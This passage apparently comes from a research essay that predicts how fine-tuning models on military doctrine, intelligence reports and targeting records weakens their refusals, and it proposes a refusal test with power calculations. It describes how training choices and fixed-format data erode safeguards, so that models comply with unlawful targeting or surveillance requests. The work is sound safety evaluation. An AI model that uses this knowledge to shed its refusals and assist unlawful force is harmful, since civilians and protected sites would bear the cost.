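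SALUTE helps answer a question that EdgeRunner 20B left open, whether training at a low learning rate teaches a model much about the military. Park and colleagues kept every learning rate below 0.00001. Their model's accuracy on multiple-choice defense questions rose from 72.0% to 85.1% after it was trained on the documents and then on the questions and answers. The ordinary chat version of Qwen3-8B scored 77.3%. A low learning rate evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning, although the same process produced the training and test questions, which may have inflated the result.

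A model trained on a broad dataset at a low learning rate will probably keep its refusals, as EdgeRunner 20B did. Datasets of very short answers may be an exception. They did a lot of damage in the experiments by Guan and colleagues, and nobody seems to have tested them at a learning rate of one millionth.

### Intelligence reports

Intelligence data can consist of reports with summaries, where the request is always the same, or of varied questions from analysts, such as what a troop movement means or who supplies a workshop. Both kinds describe violence, but the variety of the requests should affect refusals more than the violence does. At the same settings, varied questions should therefore weaken refusals more than summaries do.

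The part of this inference about variety is fairly well supported, because Cao et al. and Eiras et al. both found that varied instructions did more damage. The claim that violence matters less is much weaker, because it rests on *RefusalGuard*, which found almost equal damage from medical, math and general data but tested no dataset about violence.

Fine-tuning on summaries can also weaken a model's refusals. In the work by Qi, Panda and colleagues, fine-tuning on conversation summaries raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers by about 22 percentage points. A reasonable estimate for intelligence summaries is therefore a rise of between zero and about 20 points, depending mainly on the training settings.

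One example from Cao and colleagues suggests which refusals training on an analyst's data could weaken. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B listed tools for scraping email addresses but still refused to explain how to steal personal information for fraud. Collecting addresses looks like ordinary research, and so do many requests to gather information about a named person. Two requests can't establish a pattern, but a test of an intelligence model should include requests for unlawful surveillance phrased in the neutral language analysts use.

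MilChat, an existing model, could provide a check. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes the model, which provides information about enemy equipment to personnel on offline machines. Unlike TRACLM and SALUTE, MilChat started from a chat model, Qwen-7B-Chat, which its developers trained on military data using LoRA. Anyone with access to MilChat could run the same refusal test on it and on Qwen-7B-Chat.

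### Targeting records

Shoker and Dorsey (2026) write in *Testing the Limits* that language models helped to identify and prioritize targets in the US war with Iran, but they do not say whether anyone had fine-tuned those models on targeting records. In a dataset of targeting records, every example complies with a request about using force, often in one fixed format. A model fine-tuned on such a dataset will most likely comply with more unlawful requests in that format but keep most of its refusals in ordinary chat. This is the least certain of the three predictions.

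It follows partly from how training works. Suppose every prompt contains the same fields and every answer starts with the same symbol. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to this first symbol, *z* the raw score from which it computes that probability, and ℓ the loss on the symbol. One training step pushes the score up in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}=1-p$$

The push might be 0.95 for a record that the model would probably refuse (*p* = 0.05), but only 0.1 for one where it would probably fill in the form (*p* = 0.9). The records that the model would have refused therefore weaken refusal the most at first. But all the answers begin alike, so *p* soon approaches 1 for every record, and the push fades. The model can raise *p* by learning to fill in the form whenever it sees those fields, without changing how it answers other requests.

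General models already respond differently to technical requests. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, sent eight of them 322 requests that openly violated the laws of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90% of these, and the best refused over 98%. Mavi and colleagues still found weaknesses when requests were complex and used technical language or asked for code. A targeting form full of coordinates and abbreviations resembles those requests, so training on such forms could worsen these weaknesses.

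Fine-tuning on targeting records could also weaken refusals of unrelated requests, as fine-tuning on the conversation summaries did, since those had a fixed format too. Targeting records may also include many requests that the starting model would refuse, while math problems include almost none, so the records could push the model away from refusing much more strongly than math problems do before the effect fades.

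Most public research on planning and targeting models relies on prompts, so it does not settle how fine-tuning on defense data affects refusals. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) supplied doctrine and expert knowledge in the prompt and had a language model propose courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for its commander, in a military version of StarCraft II. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a structured prompt to make a model assign interceptors to targets. Software then converts each reply into a list of assignments and checks it.

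Defense Llama is an exception, since Drinkall lists generating courses of action among its uses, but it lacks a published before-and-after refusal test.

A more detailed account of fine-tuning on plans is hard to believe. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) reports fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 2,847 historical campaign plans annotated by 47 senior strategists. It also says that the three researchers, from universities in Denmark and Turkey, pretrained the model on 512 high-end processors for 180 days. Elsewhere, the paper gives 2,847 as the number of wargame transcripts instead of campaign plans. Even if the account is accurate, the model had no earlier refusal training for the plans to erode.

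### Choices that raise or lower the risk

The next table applies the earlier findings on training methods to the three kinds of data. Its entries are inferences too.

| Choice | Doctrine | Intelligence reports | Targeting records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning or LoRA | LoRA is usually safer, but a low learning rate may matter more | A small LoRA may be enough for summaries | The targeting tool can load a LoRA that the chat assistant does not use |
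| Batch size | Large batches lower the risk | Long reports use more memory, which can lead a team to choose small, riskier batches | Large batches may help less, because similar records push the weights in similar directions |
| Chat template | Training with markers that differ from those in use may protect refusals | The same may hold, but nobody seems to have tested it | Special markers may confine compliance to the targeting tool |
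| Refusal examples | Unlawful requests worded as doctrine questions | Requests for unlawful surveillance | Unlawful orders in the same format as the other records |
| Vendor control | The vendor can repeat refusal training afterwards | The vendor can do so only if cleared staff can examine the data and the failures | The vendor can limit the model to one tool, but may also agree to reduce refusals |

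The advice on LoRA and batch size has the strongest support, which comes from experiments by Cao, Qi, Kim and their colleagues. The advice on templates has the weakest support, because FitzGerald and colleagues saw the benefit in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and did not measure refusals.

A team training a model on targeting records also has to decide whether to keep rejected targets in the data. If it trains only on approved strikes, every object in the records leads to an attack. Records of strikes that staff rejected because a clinic was nearby would preserve the link between a protected site and a negative answer, although they are not examples of the model refusing. Nobody seems to have tested whether including them helps.

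Vendor control may soon matter most for intelligence data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the material would include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, and that company staff would need security clearances to see it. If the vendor does the training, it could mix in its original refusal examples. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* says the training would produce separate military versions, so the vendor would still have the unchanged model to compare them with.

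### A test that could prove the predictions wrong

A useful test needs three sets of requests, because you can't tell from a single refusal rate whether a model is more useful for military work or less safe. The lawful military set could be the 1,047 questions that FitzGerald and colleagues provide on request. The unlawful military set could be the 322 requests from Mavi and colleagues, and the harmful civilian set could be the 288 that Cao and colleagues used.

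If the model answers more lawful questions and its other scores stay the same, the training has reduced false refusals without visible damage. If compliance rises only on the unlawful military set, a civilian safety test would not have detected the lost refusals. The 519 multiple-choice questions from Johns and colleagues would add little evidence on refusals, since most models refuse few or none of them, but they could show whether the model's knowledge of the law had changed.

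Qwen3-32B would be a good starting model because it already has scores on two of the sets. It refused 58.4% of the 1,047 lawful questions, which leaves room for a change in either direction, and complied with only 2.1% of the civilian harmful requests. The team would have to measure both again before and after training, with the same system prompt, template and reasoning setting each time and no runtime guardrail.

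The number of requests needed depends on the smallest change that the team wants to detect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the compliance rates before and after training. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, the number of requests per model is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For a rise from 2% to 7%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0651 = 0.0847 and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is about 266 requests. Other changes need very different numbers:

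| Change in the rate | Requests per model |
| --- | --- |
| 2% to 12% | 99 |
| 2% to 7% | 266 |
| 2% to 5% | 586 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,562 |

The veterans' set of 221 questions would be too small even if it contained harmful requests. The unlawful and civilian sets are both barely large enough to detect a rise in compliance from 2% to 7%. The formula is only approximate when the model complies so rarely, and an exact test would need about 305 requests. But because both versions of the model answer the same requests, a test could compare their answers request by request, and it would need only about 155 if every changed answer went from refusal to compliance. The 1,047 lawful questions are enough to detect a fall in refusals of about 6 points.

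More requests can't make up for too few training runs. Cao and colleagues found a median difference of 5 points between the highest and lowest of three seeds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 3 points. With that much variation, the average rise would have to exceed about 7 points to be statistically significant with three runs, but only about 4 points with five. Five runs is therefore a sensible minimum for testing a prediction about a 5-point rise, and instruction-style data may need more because their results vary more.

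The experiment needs eight training sets, which a team could build from public or invented material. Two contain doctrine, one with narrow answers and one with broad instructions. Four contain reports, one set for each combination of violent or peaceful content and fixed or varied requests. One contains targeting forms, and the last contains forms of the same design for sending ambulances to addresses, which would show how much of any effect comes from the format alone. Training on each set with five seeds makes 40 runs, compared with 138 in the study by Cao and colleagues.

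| Training data | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow doctrine answers, learning rate of one millionth | Harmful compliance rises by less than 5 points | An average rise of 5 points or more |
| Broad doctrine instructions, LoRA settings from Cao and colleagues | Harmful compliance rises by at least 10 points | An average rise below 5 points (5 to 10 would be inconclusive) |
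| Four sets of reports | Varied requests increase compliance more than violent content does | Violent content increases it as much or more |
| Targeting forms | Unlawful requests in the trained format gain more compliance than the same requests in ordinary chat | Compliance rises as much or more in ordinary chat, or does not rise in the trained format |

The narrow doctrine run should count only if the model also gets better at new doctrine questions. To test the targeting prediction, the team has to write each unlawful request twice, once as a chat message and once as a filled-in form. Some violations in the set from Mavi and colleagues won't fit a targeting form, so the team may need to write more to reach 266.

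Shoker and Dorsey argue that a test of targeting has to cover the whole system, including the data, the interface, the staff and the pace of work, because a model that does well in a static test may behave differently when people have only seconds to judge its output. That is a good reason not to approve a targeting system on refusal scores alone, but the refusal test is still worth running because a model that helps with openly unlawful requests under calm conditions is already unsuitable. The test requests are unclassified, so a vendor that trains on secret records could publish its model's refusal rates before and after training without revealing the records.
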